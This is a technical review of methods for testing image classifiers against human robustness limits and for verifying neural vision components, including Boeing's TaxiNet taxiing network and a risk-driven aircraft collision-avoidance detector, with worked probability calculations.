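None of the 13 image classifiers that the team tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The result for ResNet50 under Gaussian noise helps explain this finding, which may be less damning than it sounds.

The team drew 200 batches of 50 images and added noise up to the human limit of 0.91. ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy versions, an estimated loss of 0.0045, with a standard error of 0.0061. To pass, the loss has to be zero or less even after adding a margin for sampling error, which is 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence:

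0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145.

This is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. For unchanged answers, the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085, and it fails again.

The estimated loss of accuracy is under half a percentage point, but the error rate roughly doubled, from 0.47% to 0.92%. The test cannot show whether that matters, because its tolerance is zero. It may also be impossible to pass at this sample size, because the margin of error is a full percentage point, and a component that started at 99.53% accuracy would gain only 0.47 points if it made no mistakes on the noisy images. A larger sample would shrink the margin, but a manufacturer would still do better to decide on a tolerable loss first and test against that.

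The size of a model's accuracy loss is more informative than whether it passes or fails, because small and large losses both count as failures. On ImageNet photographs, no model lost more than about half a percentage point within the human-tolerated range. On CIFAR-10, one model lost eight points under changes of contrast.

Hu and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from standard benchmarks. Under JPEG compression, the model that came first on the CIFAR-10 benchmark was only fifth of seven at keeping its answers correct. Another model was second on the benchmark and second at staying correct, but last at keeping its answers the same, with 93.7% unchanged against 97.7% for the best model. An engineer would want to know about these differences. Some of the ImageNet ranking changes are less convincing. Under Gaussian noise, one model fell from first on the benchmark to fifth of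 six for unchanged answers, but it was only 0.12 percentage points behind the top model, much less than the standard error in the ResNet50 example.

### Benchmarks for damaged images

The ImageNet-C benchmark applies common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, frost and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five preset strengths. Its mean corruption error is the ratio of a model's error rate to AlexNet's, averaged over all the kinds of damage. If a model misclassifies 30% of blurred images and AlexNet 60%, the ratio for blur is 0.5. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still reports results on the benchmark's 15 kinds of damage, along with newer collections that add 22 more. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach, with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths, to 13 models that handle both images and text.

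ImageNet-C's five preset strengths leave gaps in the range of corruption it tests. Members of Hu's group measured these gaps in a follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They divided the Δv scale into 40 equal steps and counted how many ImageNet-C covered with at least 20 images. Coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur to 59% for brightness. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark had almost no images below 0.5, and two models that scored about the same on it scored differently once the test also covered lighter noise.

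Shen and colleagues replace the five strengths with a curve. Let s(v) be the share of correct answers at visual change v. Their robustness score is the area under the curve from v = 0 to v = 1, which is the average accuracy if every degree of visual change is equally common. They drew the same curve for people, using 7,718 online participants, 14 kinds of damage and 16 categories of object, again with 200 milliseconds per image. Two further numbers compare the curves:

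human-relative index = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under people's curve);

superiority index = (area by which the model leads) / (area under the model's curve).

Suppose the area under the human curve is 0.80, and the model's curve falls below it by an area of 0.10 at mild damage but rises above it by 0.02 at severe damage. The area under the model's curve is then 0.72, its human-relative index is 0.875 and its superiority index is about 0.03. Combining the two indices would hide that the model is worse than people in light fog and better in thick fog.

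None of the 21 reported models matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people only when the visual change exceeded 0.85, but their answers were at least as consistent as people's at every level. People handled four kinds of noise about equally well, while the models' performance differed between them. A tester can therefore reuse one set of human results for all four, but has to run the model on each.

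The score treats all degrees of image damage as equally common, though in practice they are not. Shen and colleagues note that a tester can substitute other weights, such as giving heavy snow more weight for the Arctic. With realistic weights, the results at mild damage would probably affect the score most, since most pictures from a working camera are not close to unrecognisable.

Other researchers have found that machines do better against people. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), 90 people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory, and the best of 52 models matched or beat them on most of 17 sets of altered images. Shen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own fuller coverage of the range. Their use of online volunteers doesn't obviously explain it, since distractions and poor screens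 at home should lower the human scores and make the machines look better. The two studies also used different images and models, so coverage may not fully explain the disagreement.

The best models have since improved, and their training data have grown. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that models now learn from images collected across the web, many of which are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that the model was trained on images with similar damage. They invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 19 people in a laboratory, allowing 2.5 seconds per image. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people still outperformed every model on the strongest version of the one that breaks the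 picture into bent vertical lines.

Artificial distortions are a sensible way to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar images. They are a poor guide to how well it will work in a rear-view camera, where frost is much more common than mosaic distortion. For that use, it hardly matters whether the model handles frost because it generalises well or because it was trained on frosty pictures, as long as the frost in the test resembles real frost.

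### Mistakes on the same images

Equal accuracy does not mean equal decisions. A person and a detector may each recognise 90 of 100 obstacles in fog and miss completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency, an application of a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. In the fog example, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the person and the detector miss the same ten obstacles, they agree on every image and κ is 1. If they share only one miss, they agree on 82 images, the number expected by chance, and κ is 0. If they share none, κ is about −0.11.

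The 2020 study used images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331. Between ResNet50 and a person, it was 0.068, barely above chance, although it was 0.711 between ResNet50 and a network designed to imitate the brain. In the larger 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate models made mistakes more like people's on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes. This was not true of the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people. Li and colleagues found κ values between 0 and 0.4 for much newer models, about the same range as before.

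The models therefore matched people's accuracy without making decisions the way people do. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data and graded each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy, which avoids the problem with Δv. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agree with each other. The ranking of models also changed with difficulty. Older convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like errors under severe distortion.

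Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that these comparisons need care. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. The gap remained in their reanalysis, but many differences between models did not. They recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%, because high accuracy distorts the measure. If a detector never errs, observed and expected agreement both equal the person's accuracy, so κ is 0, the same as for a detector that errs at random.

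How closely a model's decisions match people's can also change without anyone building a better model. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that filtering out fine detail brings the two closer.

Whether an engineer should want human-like mistakes depends on the rest of the system. Xu and colleagues argue that a machine that errs as people do is easier to predict, which helps anyone deciding when to trust it. But when a warning chime backs up a driver who is reversing with a camera screen, it helps if the detector and the driver make different mistakes. If each misses ten obstacles in 100, ten get past both when κ is 1, but only one does when κ is 0. Low error consistency is therefore no reason to reject the detector, though it does mean that a good average score cannot support the claim that the machine "sees what a driver sees".

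### Whose decision, and after how long a look

People disagree with one another, so "a person's decision" needs a definition. Hu and colleagues use the average of a crowd, which is fairly safe within the tolerated range because average accuracy there is as good as on the original images. Beyond that range, agreement breaks down. Xu and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlap less as images get worse, until almost no agreement is left. They therefore divide a model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other, and leave out images that nobody can recognise. If the model's agreement with people is 0.2 and two people's agreement with each other is 0.4, the model scores 0.5. Even a stable average can hide a minority who no longer see the car, and a manufacturer might prefer to know what the most attentive tenth of drivers can do. Disagreement among radiologists poses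 the same problem in cancer screening.

Viewing time makes a larger difference. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people objects turned at odd angles and offered two names for each. Participants chose correctly 69.8% of the time after seeing the object for 40 milliseconds, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds, and 98.9% when they could look as long as they wanted, which took them two seconds on average. The best of five vision networks reached 70.1%, about as well as people did in 40 milliseconds but far worse than they did with unlimited time. The researchers had picked many of the poses because another network failed on them, which may exaggerate the gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, reached 97.7%.

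Researchers chose a viewing time of 200 milliseconds to limit the brain's chance to go back over an image, because many of the networks process it in a single pass. This makes the comparison with the networks fair, but a buyer wants to know what a driver could have seen in the time available. A car reversing at 5 km/h covers 28 centimetres in 200 milliseconds and nearly three metres in two seconds, so the right viewing time for a parking aid probably lies in between. Longer looks would generally widen the human-tolerated range, so the published limits are probably too lenient wherever a driver has time for a second glance.

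How long people see an image also affects how closely their mistakes match a model's, so a comparison is incomplete without the viewing time. *HumanVQA* (2026), a test with 960 questions about images, includes human answers under several viewing conditions. If the errors of a model called SigLIP were random, it would disagree on about 430 questions with the majority of people who only glimpsed the image. It disagreed on about 370, fewer than with any other group of viewers.

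The limits also depend on the images used to measure them. For JPEG compression, people's tolerance ended at 0.94 on ImageNet photographs and at 0.60 on the blurrier CIFAR-10 images, so a manufacturer who fits a different camera cannot copy the published table. Hu and colleagues reply that collecting new human data costs little compared with labelling a training set, and that the results carry over to other images of the same kind, such as road scenes from one region taken at the same resolution. That seems right for cars. But they tested only whether people could tell that a picture shows a car, and people may tolerate much less distortion when they have to spot a small child at the edge of the frame. The experiment also used digitally added frost rather than pictures taken through a frozen lens.

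The first requirement largely avoids the problem of holding a machine to a fallible human standard. It scores the component against the true labels and takes only the range of changes from people, so the component gets no credit for repeating a human error. The second requirement allows a wrong answer to stay wrong, which is a reason to use it alongside the first rather than instead of it.

The harder problem is that the standard sets no requirement outside the human-tolerated range. Li and colleagues' best models were far better than the best person at recognising objects behind stickers and geometric shapes, so a limit based on human performance can be lower than what a machine could achieve. In other conditions, people and machines may both see too poorly. A driver who cannot make out the road in fog can slow down or stop, and some rules for automated driving take that response into account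 by using a careful driver as the comparison. Hu and colleagues' experiment did not, because the only possible responses were "car" and "not car".

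## Steering an aircraft along a taxiway

TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, is the vision component of a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It receives images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's offset (its distance in metres from the centreline) and heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). A controller uses these estimates to choose a steering command. The system is a closed loop, because each estimate affects the aircraft's course and therefore the next image.

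Boeing set two requirements for the whole system. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline to remain on the taxiway, and its heading error must stay within 35 degrees because a larger angle makes it hard to manoeuvre. On a set of test images, TaxiNet's estimates were wrong by 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees on average. These averages don't show whether the errors ever add up to an excursion, even though they are far below the limits. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) uses a similar taxiing system to separate the accuracy of the component from properties of the system, such as staying on the runway. It leaves the numerical link between the two to future work.

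Two studies of TaxiNet, by largely the same team, link the network's estimates to the aircraft's safety. One determines, without using the network, which estimates would be safe. The other uses the network's measured errors to calculate how often the aircraft would fail.

### Leaving the network out

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use assume-guarantee reasoning, a way of proving something about a system one part at a time. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the requirement. The rule is:

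if M₁ satisfies P whenever an assumption A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

M₁ is conventional engineering that established tools can analyse. M₂ includes a large network, a camera and the weather, and nobody can model all of that precisely. The team therefore analyses M₁ alone and computes the A that M₁ needs.

Many assumptions about the network would be enough to keep the system safe. One is that the network is always right, but this is far stronger than safety requires. The weakest sufficient assumption rules out every network that can cause a failure and no others.

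The team's model is coarse. It divides the taxiway into three zones (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 m from the centreline) and headings into three ranges (pointing left, straight and pointing right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). That makes nine possible estimates, which the controller turns into only three commands:

| Command | Estimates that trigger it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | Centre, straight; left zone, pointing right; right zone, pointing left |
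| Turn right | Left zone, straight; left zone, pointing left; centre, pointing left |
| Turn left | Right zone, straight; right zone, pointing right; centre, pointing right |

In the aircraft model, if the aircraft is pointing straight ahead and turns left or right, it moves one zone to that side and then points that way. If it already points to one side, keeping its heading moves it one zone further to that side, turning back straightens it, and turning further exceeds the heading limit. Moving outwards from an outer zone takes it off the taxiway.

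The team first checked that this model never fails when every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller itself. The algorithm for the weakest assumption then has five steps:

1. Let the network report anything at any moment, however wrong, and find every sequence of events that ends in a failure.
2. Work backwards from each failure. The network cannot influence how the aircraft moves once the controller has given a command, so if that movement ends in a failure, the situation just before it counts as a failure too. After this step, the last event before every failure is an estimate.
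3. Merge sequences that differ only in events hidden inside M₁. If any of the merged sequences fails, treat the whole group as failing, because a guarantee has to cover the worst of them.
4. Add the sequences that can never occur in this system and leave them unrestricted, since they do no harm.
5. Delete the failures. The sequences that remain make up the weakest assumption.

### Good and bad mistakes

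From the failures in step 5, the team also extracts simple rules about single images. Each rule says which estimates are acceptable when the aircraft is in a given state:

| True position | True heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre | Pointing left | Go straight, turn right | 6 |
| Centre | Pointing right | Go straight, turn left | 6 |
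| Left zone | Straight | Go straight, turn right | 6 |
| Right zone | Straight | Go straight, turn left | 6 |
| Left zone | Pointing left | Turn right | 3 |
| Right zone | Pointing right | Turn left | 3 |

The other two combinations, such as being in the left zone and pointing right, never arise in this model.

The last rule applies when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m right of the centreline and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees right. TaxiNet must then output one of three combinations, all of which make the controller turn left: the same offset and heading ranges; the same offset range with a heading within about 11.7 degrees of straight; or an offset of at most 2.7 m with the same heading range.

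Suppose the aircraft is 7 m right of the centreline and points 30 degrees right. An estimate of 0 m and 15 degrees right is wrong by 7 m and 15 degrees, yet the rule accepts it. Now suppose the aircraft is 2.8 m right and points 12 degrees right. An estimate of 2.6 m and 11 degrees is almost perfect, but the controller reads it as "centre, straight" and keeps going, so the rule forbids it. An average error would rank these two estimates the wrong way round. (The second verdict is also partly an artefact of the coarse zones, since a real aircraft 2.8 m from the centreline would have some distance to go before it left the taxiway.)

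The rules suggest a component-level metric: the share of images on which the estimate is acceptable, whether or not it is correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using the rules in testing and training but leave that for later. Their published figures are enough for a rough calculation. When the aircraft is in the right zone, TaxiNet reports "right zone" 60.2% of the time and "centre" 39.8%. When it points right, TaxiNet reports that correctly 51.6% of the time and reports "straight" 37.7%. If the two kinds of error are independent, as the team's model assumes, the chance of an acceptable estimate is

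0.398 × 0.516 + 0.602 × (0.516 + 0.377) ≈ 0.74,

although both parts of the estimate are correct only 0.602 × 0.516, or 31%, of the time. For an aircraft in the left zone that points left, both parts are also correct 31% of the time, but the estimate is acceptable 97% of the time. A test that counted correct answers would rate the two sides equally, yet a dangerous estimate is almost nine times as likely on the right.

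Completing the proof would require showing that TaxiNet always satisfies the assumption. The team considers that infeasible, and the 74% figure suggests that TaxiNet does not always satisfy it. They can, however, monitor the estimates in operation and abort when a sequence violates the assumption. Because the true position is unknown then, they compute a second version of the assumption that refers only to estimates. This version has seven states, one for each row of the table, and in effect works by dead reckoning. The monitor starts from a known position and uses the commands to track where the aircraft must be. With 101 offset zones instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

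The team confirmed that the model with this monitor never breaks either requirement, but on a real taxiway a gust of wind or a slippery patch could make the monitor's count wrong. The monitor also interrupts the aircraft, and the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

### From a confusion matrix to a failure rate

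The weakest assumption comes from a worst-case analysis, in which any estimate can occur at any time. An engineer would also like to know how often TaxiNet's real errors lead to a failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate this from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true state is reported as each possible state. They used 11,108 images from their industrial partner. This is the matrix for headings:

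| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Pointing left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Pointing right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, TaxiNet reports a straight aircraft as pointing left with probability 2,139 / 7,035, or 0.304. A second matrix covers the offset in five zones, each 3.2 m wide.

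These probabilities replace the camera and the network. Together with the controller and the aircraft model, they form a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s → s′) = Σ α(s, y) × 1[f(s, g(y)) = s′], summed over all estimates y.

Here α(s, y) is the probability that TaxiNet outputs y when the true state is s, g(y) is the controller's command, and f(s, g(y)) is the state the aircraft reaches from s under that command. The size of the network does not affect the calculation. A standard program computes the failure probability over 30 decisions in under a tenth of a second.

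The first two decisions are easy to work out by hand. The aircraft starts in the centre and straight. In that position, TaxiNet reports the offset as centre with probability 0.842, left 0.010 and right 0.148, and the heading as straight with probability 0.675, left 0.304 and right 0.021. The controller wrongly turns right if the estimate is "centre, pointing left", or if it is "left of centre" with a heading that is straight or left:

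0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266.

The aircraft is now right of centre and points right, so it needs to turn left. If it turns right again, it exceeds 35 degrees. In this state TaxiNet reports "centre" with probability 0.339, "left of centre" with probability 0.001, "pointing left" with probability 0.107 and "straight" with probability 0.377. The same combinations as before produce a right turn:

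0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.037.

Multiplying the two gives 0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098, so about 1% of runs exceed the heading limit by the second decision.

The mirror-image path contributes almost nothing. The aircraft wrongly turns left at the start with probability 0.121, but it then has to turn left again. For that to happen, TaxiNet must either classify an aircraft that points left as pointing right, which never happened in 2,101 images, or place it on the wrong side of the centreline and also classify it as straight, which has a probability of about 0.00004. The whole path occurs about five times in a million runs. The count of zero doesn't prove that the first error is impossible, but its true rate is very probably below 0.14%, and even at that rate only about 0.01% of runs would fail on the left.

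### Which errors to fix

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide what to improve. The table below shows what happens if the system classifies every image in one cell of the heading matrix correctly and nothing else changes. An aircraft starting at the centre takes at least three decisions to leave the taxiway, usually a mistaken right turn followed by two decisions to go straight.

| Error corrected | Images | Heading accuracy | Exceeds 35 degrees within two decisions | Leaves the taxiway within three |
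|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.0% | 0.98% | 0.91% |
| Straight, reported left | 2,139 | 89.3% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Pointing right, reported straight | 744 | 76.7% | 0.97% | 0.16% |
| Pointing right, reported left | 211 | 71.9% | 0.01% | 0.31% |

For the heading limit, correcting the 211 images in the last row removes 99% of the early failures, even though these images make up only 6% of the heading errors and correcting them raises accuracy by less than two percentage points. Correcting the 744 images in the row above raises accuracy by almost seven points but does almost nothing to keep the aircraft within the limit, because reporting "straight" doesn't make the controller turn further right.

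For the edge of the taxiway, by contrast, the 744 errors matter more than the 211. The most important error overall is the one in 2,139 images, where TaxiNet reports a straight aircraft as pointing left, because it starts nearly all the failures of both kinds. It is also the most common error, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would rightly fix it first here. But that developer would then probably turn to the 744 images, which would hardly change how often the aircraft exceeds the heading limit. Training could use such a ranking by giving more weight to riskier errors.

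### Rejecting suspect images

Another way to reduce failures is to discard images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues built a run-time check for TaxiNet, using a separate set of 5,554 images to look for combinations of neuron values that occurred only when the estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a combination, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system enters a safe state.

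Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. On those, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and offset accuracy from 62% to 66%. These gains are modest, but the failure rate falls by more than half. With the new matrices, the chance of a wrong right turn at the start drops from 0.266 to 0.237 and the chance of making it worse drops from 0.037 to 0.018, so the share of runs that exceed the heading limit by the second decision falls from 1% to about 0.4%. The check helps mostly by catching images in which TaxiNet reported an aircraft pointing right as pointing left. It rejected 64% of those 211 images, compared with 18% of all images.

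In the model, each new picture has a 17.9% chance of rejection, independent of the others. Ten rejections in a row, which stop the aircraft, then have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But if low sun or a dirty lens causes the first rejection, the next nine pictures will probably have the same problem, and the aircraft will stop far more often than the model predicts.

### Bright and dark

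All these probabilities assume that the 11,108 images are representative of what the camera will record. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as "centre, pointing left", which is the most damaging error. It classified 499 dark images correctly and made that error on 621.

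The team then built one Markov chain for each kind of light and joined them end to end. Each stretch lasts 20 steps, and the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%. These are the worst-case failure probabilities over two stretches:

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
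| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and only a little over half the true figure for a dark one. It applies to an airport where the light changes at random from one step to the next. An operator who had only this figure would reject the system, whereas one who had the whole table could at least consider restricting it to good light, though a 3% chance of failure in 40 steps would be unacceptable anyway. The contrast between the rows is more trustworthy than any single number in them, since Watson and colleagues warn that their models are too abstract for the exact percentages to mean much.

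For cases where the order of light and dark stretches is unpredictable, the team gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. For starting positions where this probability is at most 0.306 on either kind of stretch, the probability of failure over k stretches in any order is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ. That is 52% for two stretches and 84% for five. The bound is valid but loose, and it mainly confirms that this system should not be used for taxiing in the dark.

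Splitting the data also requires an expert to know in advance which conditions matter. Light was a fairly obvious choice, but an earlier set of simulator tests showed that other conditions are harder to guess.

### Errors that last

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, connected an early version of TaxiNet to a flight simulator and ran the complete loop more than 4,000 times, for 30 seconds each. They varied the time of day, the weather and the starting position. Boeing's main requirement here was stricter, as the aircraft always had to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because the aircraft started up to 8 m away, the researchers gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there. It met this relaxed requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated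 the failed runs and gave the controller the true position instead of TaxiNet's estimates, every run succeeded, so the network's estimates caused all the failures.

Two of the causes would have been hard to spot in a confusion matrix. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's shadow entered the picture and performance became erratic. The problem disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. Where another runway crossed the first, the markings were no longer visible and the aircraft veered off completely.

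The Markov chain draws every error independently, but a shadow or a crossing stays in view for many images in a row. In the worked example, failure requires TaxiNet to report "pointing left" twice, first with probability 0.304 and then with probability 0.107, which makes about 3.3% for the pair. If one shadow instead causes both mistakes, so that the second never occurs without the first, the pair has a probability of 10.7%, and the share of runs that exceed the heading limit rises from about 1% to about 3%, even though the confusion matrix is the same. Persistent errors can also help in some states, for instance if TaxiNet keeps reporting "pointing left" when the aircraft does point left, but a safety case can't assume that they will. Pedestrian detectors have a similar problem when they miss the same person in several consecutive frames.

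Retraining on more varied simulated images raised the success rate from 55% to as much as 86% and cut runway departures to 0.5%. The aircraft still typically strayed by several metres at the crossing, even after the researchers added extra images of it. Closed-loop tests like these don't assume independent errors or rely on coarse zones, so they are a valuable check on the Markov chain. However, they cover only the simulated runs, and simulated shadows may differ from real ones.

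### Small samples and wide zones

Even if the images are representative, a matrix based on a finite sample is only an estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but their software could not compute them for more than four steps within two hours. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the single probabilities in the model with intervals from the start.

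Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use such intervals while the system is running. Their program, called a shield, keeps a range of probabilities for where the aircraft might be and blocks any action that is not safe enough across the whole range. In their example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. A report arrives that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is now between

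(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54 and (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87.

If an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the shield blocks it, because the true probability could be as low as 0.54.

This approach handles a new controller better than new weather. A new controller changes how often the aircraft is in each state but not the rows of the confusion matrix. New weather changes the rows, and the guarantee then holds only if they stay within the intervals. There is no particular reason to expect that they will, because the width of the intervals depends on how many images the team collected, not on how much the weather varies. The version of the shield with a full guarantee was also too slow for the largest models that Scarbro and Mangal tried.

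The zones in the five-zone model are also so wide that an aircraft pointing 12 degrees right and one pointing 34 degrees right are in the same state, although a further right turn would take only the second past the limit. TaxiNet's accuracy may vary within a zone too. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) handles this by fitting a curve to how accuracy changes with the state and combining it with confidence intervals so that the result errs on the safe side.

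Other researchers avoid confusion matrices by training a second network to generate the image that the camera would record in any given state. They then prove properties of the whole loop, including the image generation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, report that this has already worked for a taxiing system. Their own image generator takes physical conditions such as lighting as explicit inputs, so researchers can specify which conditions a proof covers. With 50,000 parameters, it reproduces unseen taxiway images more faithfully than an older generator with 2.76 million.

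Proofs of this kind take a lot of computing. One, for a simulated car that must brake before an obstacle, took 1,043 hours on a specialised chip, compared with a fraction of a second for the Markov chain. The proofs also hold only for the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues measured the resemblance on simulated frames, and no formal result connects their generator to a real wing-mounted camera.

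## Detecting other aircraft in time to avoid them

The rules for TaxiNet divide its estimates into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but some tasks need a finer scale. An aircraft that watches for others with a camera can miss an approaching aircraft in several pictures and still have time to climb out of its way, while a miss a few seconds later may be fatal. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) rate the severity of each error by what is likely to happen afterwards, and train the component to avoid the severe ones.

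### The price of an error

The calculation needs a finished controller and an error model, which is an estimate of how often the component makes each error in each situation. Let s be the true state of the system, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and let ε be the component's error, so that the controller receives s + ε. Corso and colleagues suppose that the component makes this error once, that the controller responds to it, and that all later errors follow the error model. The total cost from then on, Z(s, ε), is partly a matter of chance. The simplest risk function is its average:

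ρ(s, ε) = E[Z(s, ε)].

This average is only as good as the error model, which a developer has to guess if the component does not exist yet. A more cautious choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. CVaR with parameter α averages the worst 1 − α share of them:

ρ_α(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)].

In the aircraft experiment, the cost is 150 minus the vertical distance in metres between the two aircraft when they meet, with a minimum of zero. Suppose that, after an error, eight encounters in ten end with the aircraft 150 m apart vertically (cost 0), one with them 100 m apart (cost 50) and one with them at the same height (cost 150). The plain average (α = 0) is 20, the average of the worst 20% is 100, and the average of the worst 10% is 150.

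The training loss adds this price to the ordinary error:

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ_α(s, ŝ − s).

Here ŝ is the component's estimate, L is a standard measure of error, such as the squared difference, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If a situation is equally dangerous whatever the component reports, the second term is the same for every estimate and has no effect on training.

### A leaning pendulum

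The researchers first tried this on a rod that a motor must balance upright, with a camera to show how far it leans. A tilt of more than 45 degrees counts as failure. The controller can prevent that as long as it receives the true angle and speed.

Suppose the rod leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to the right and is momentarily still. Gravity pulls it over with a torque of about 0.99 newton-metres. The controller's formula gives a torque of 1.09 in the opposite direction, which is just enough. If the component overestimates the tilt by 0.2, the formula gives 2.18, but the motor is limited to 2, and the rod swings back faster than necessary. If the component underestimates the tilt by 0.2, the rod seems upright, so the motor does nothing and the rod keeps falling. The squared error is the same for both mistakes, but the risk function has a higher value for the second.

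With ordinary training on 10,000 noisy images, the rod stayed up for an average of 234 out of a possible 500 steps. With the risk-sensitive loss, it stayed up for 492 steps at the best of five settings of α. All five settings did better than ordinary training. The highest α did worst of the five, at 391 steps, probably because a sufficiently pessimistic calculation predicts failure in every situation, so accuracy seems to make no difference.

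A second technique changes the training data instead of the loss. It gives each state a weight,

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0),

which is the price of the worst error minus the price of no error, and collects more examples where the weight is high. With only 50 examples, evenly spread data kept the rod up for 152 steps on average, while weighted data kept it up for all 500 in each of five trials. Again, this was the best setting of α. The other four averaged between 273 and 438 steps, with standard errors of up to 102, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

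### Just enough time

In the aircraft experiment, a neural network tries to detect an intruder (the other aircraft) in each picture. Once it detects one, the aircraft queries the intruder for its height and speed, so the risk function only has to account for missed detections. The controller can make the aircraft climb or descend at 8 m/s, or do nothing.

A simplified case shows how the consequences of a missed detection depend on when it happens. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and must be 50 m apart vertically when they meet. If one climbs at an average of 8 m/s, it needs 6.25 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to start climbing.

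| Time left | Height gained if detected now | Height gained if detected a second later | Effect of the one-second miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 160 m | 152 m | None |
| 7 s | 56 m | 48 m | Causes a near-collision |
| 5 s | 40 m | 32 m | None, as the near-collision happens anyway |

The weights Corso and colleagues computed follow this pattern. They are highest when there is just enough time to resolve the conflict and low when a collision is imminent, even though those states are the most dangerous.

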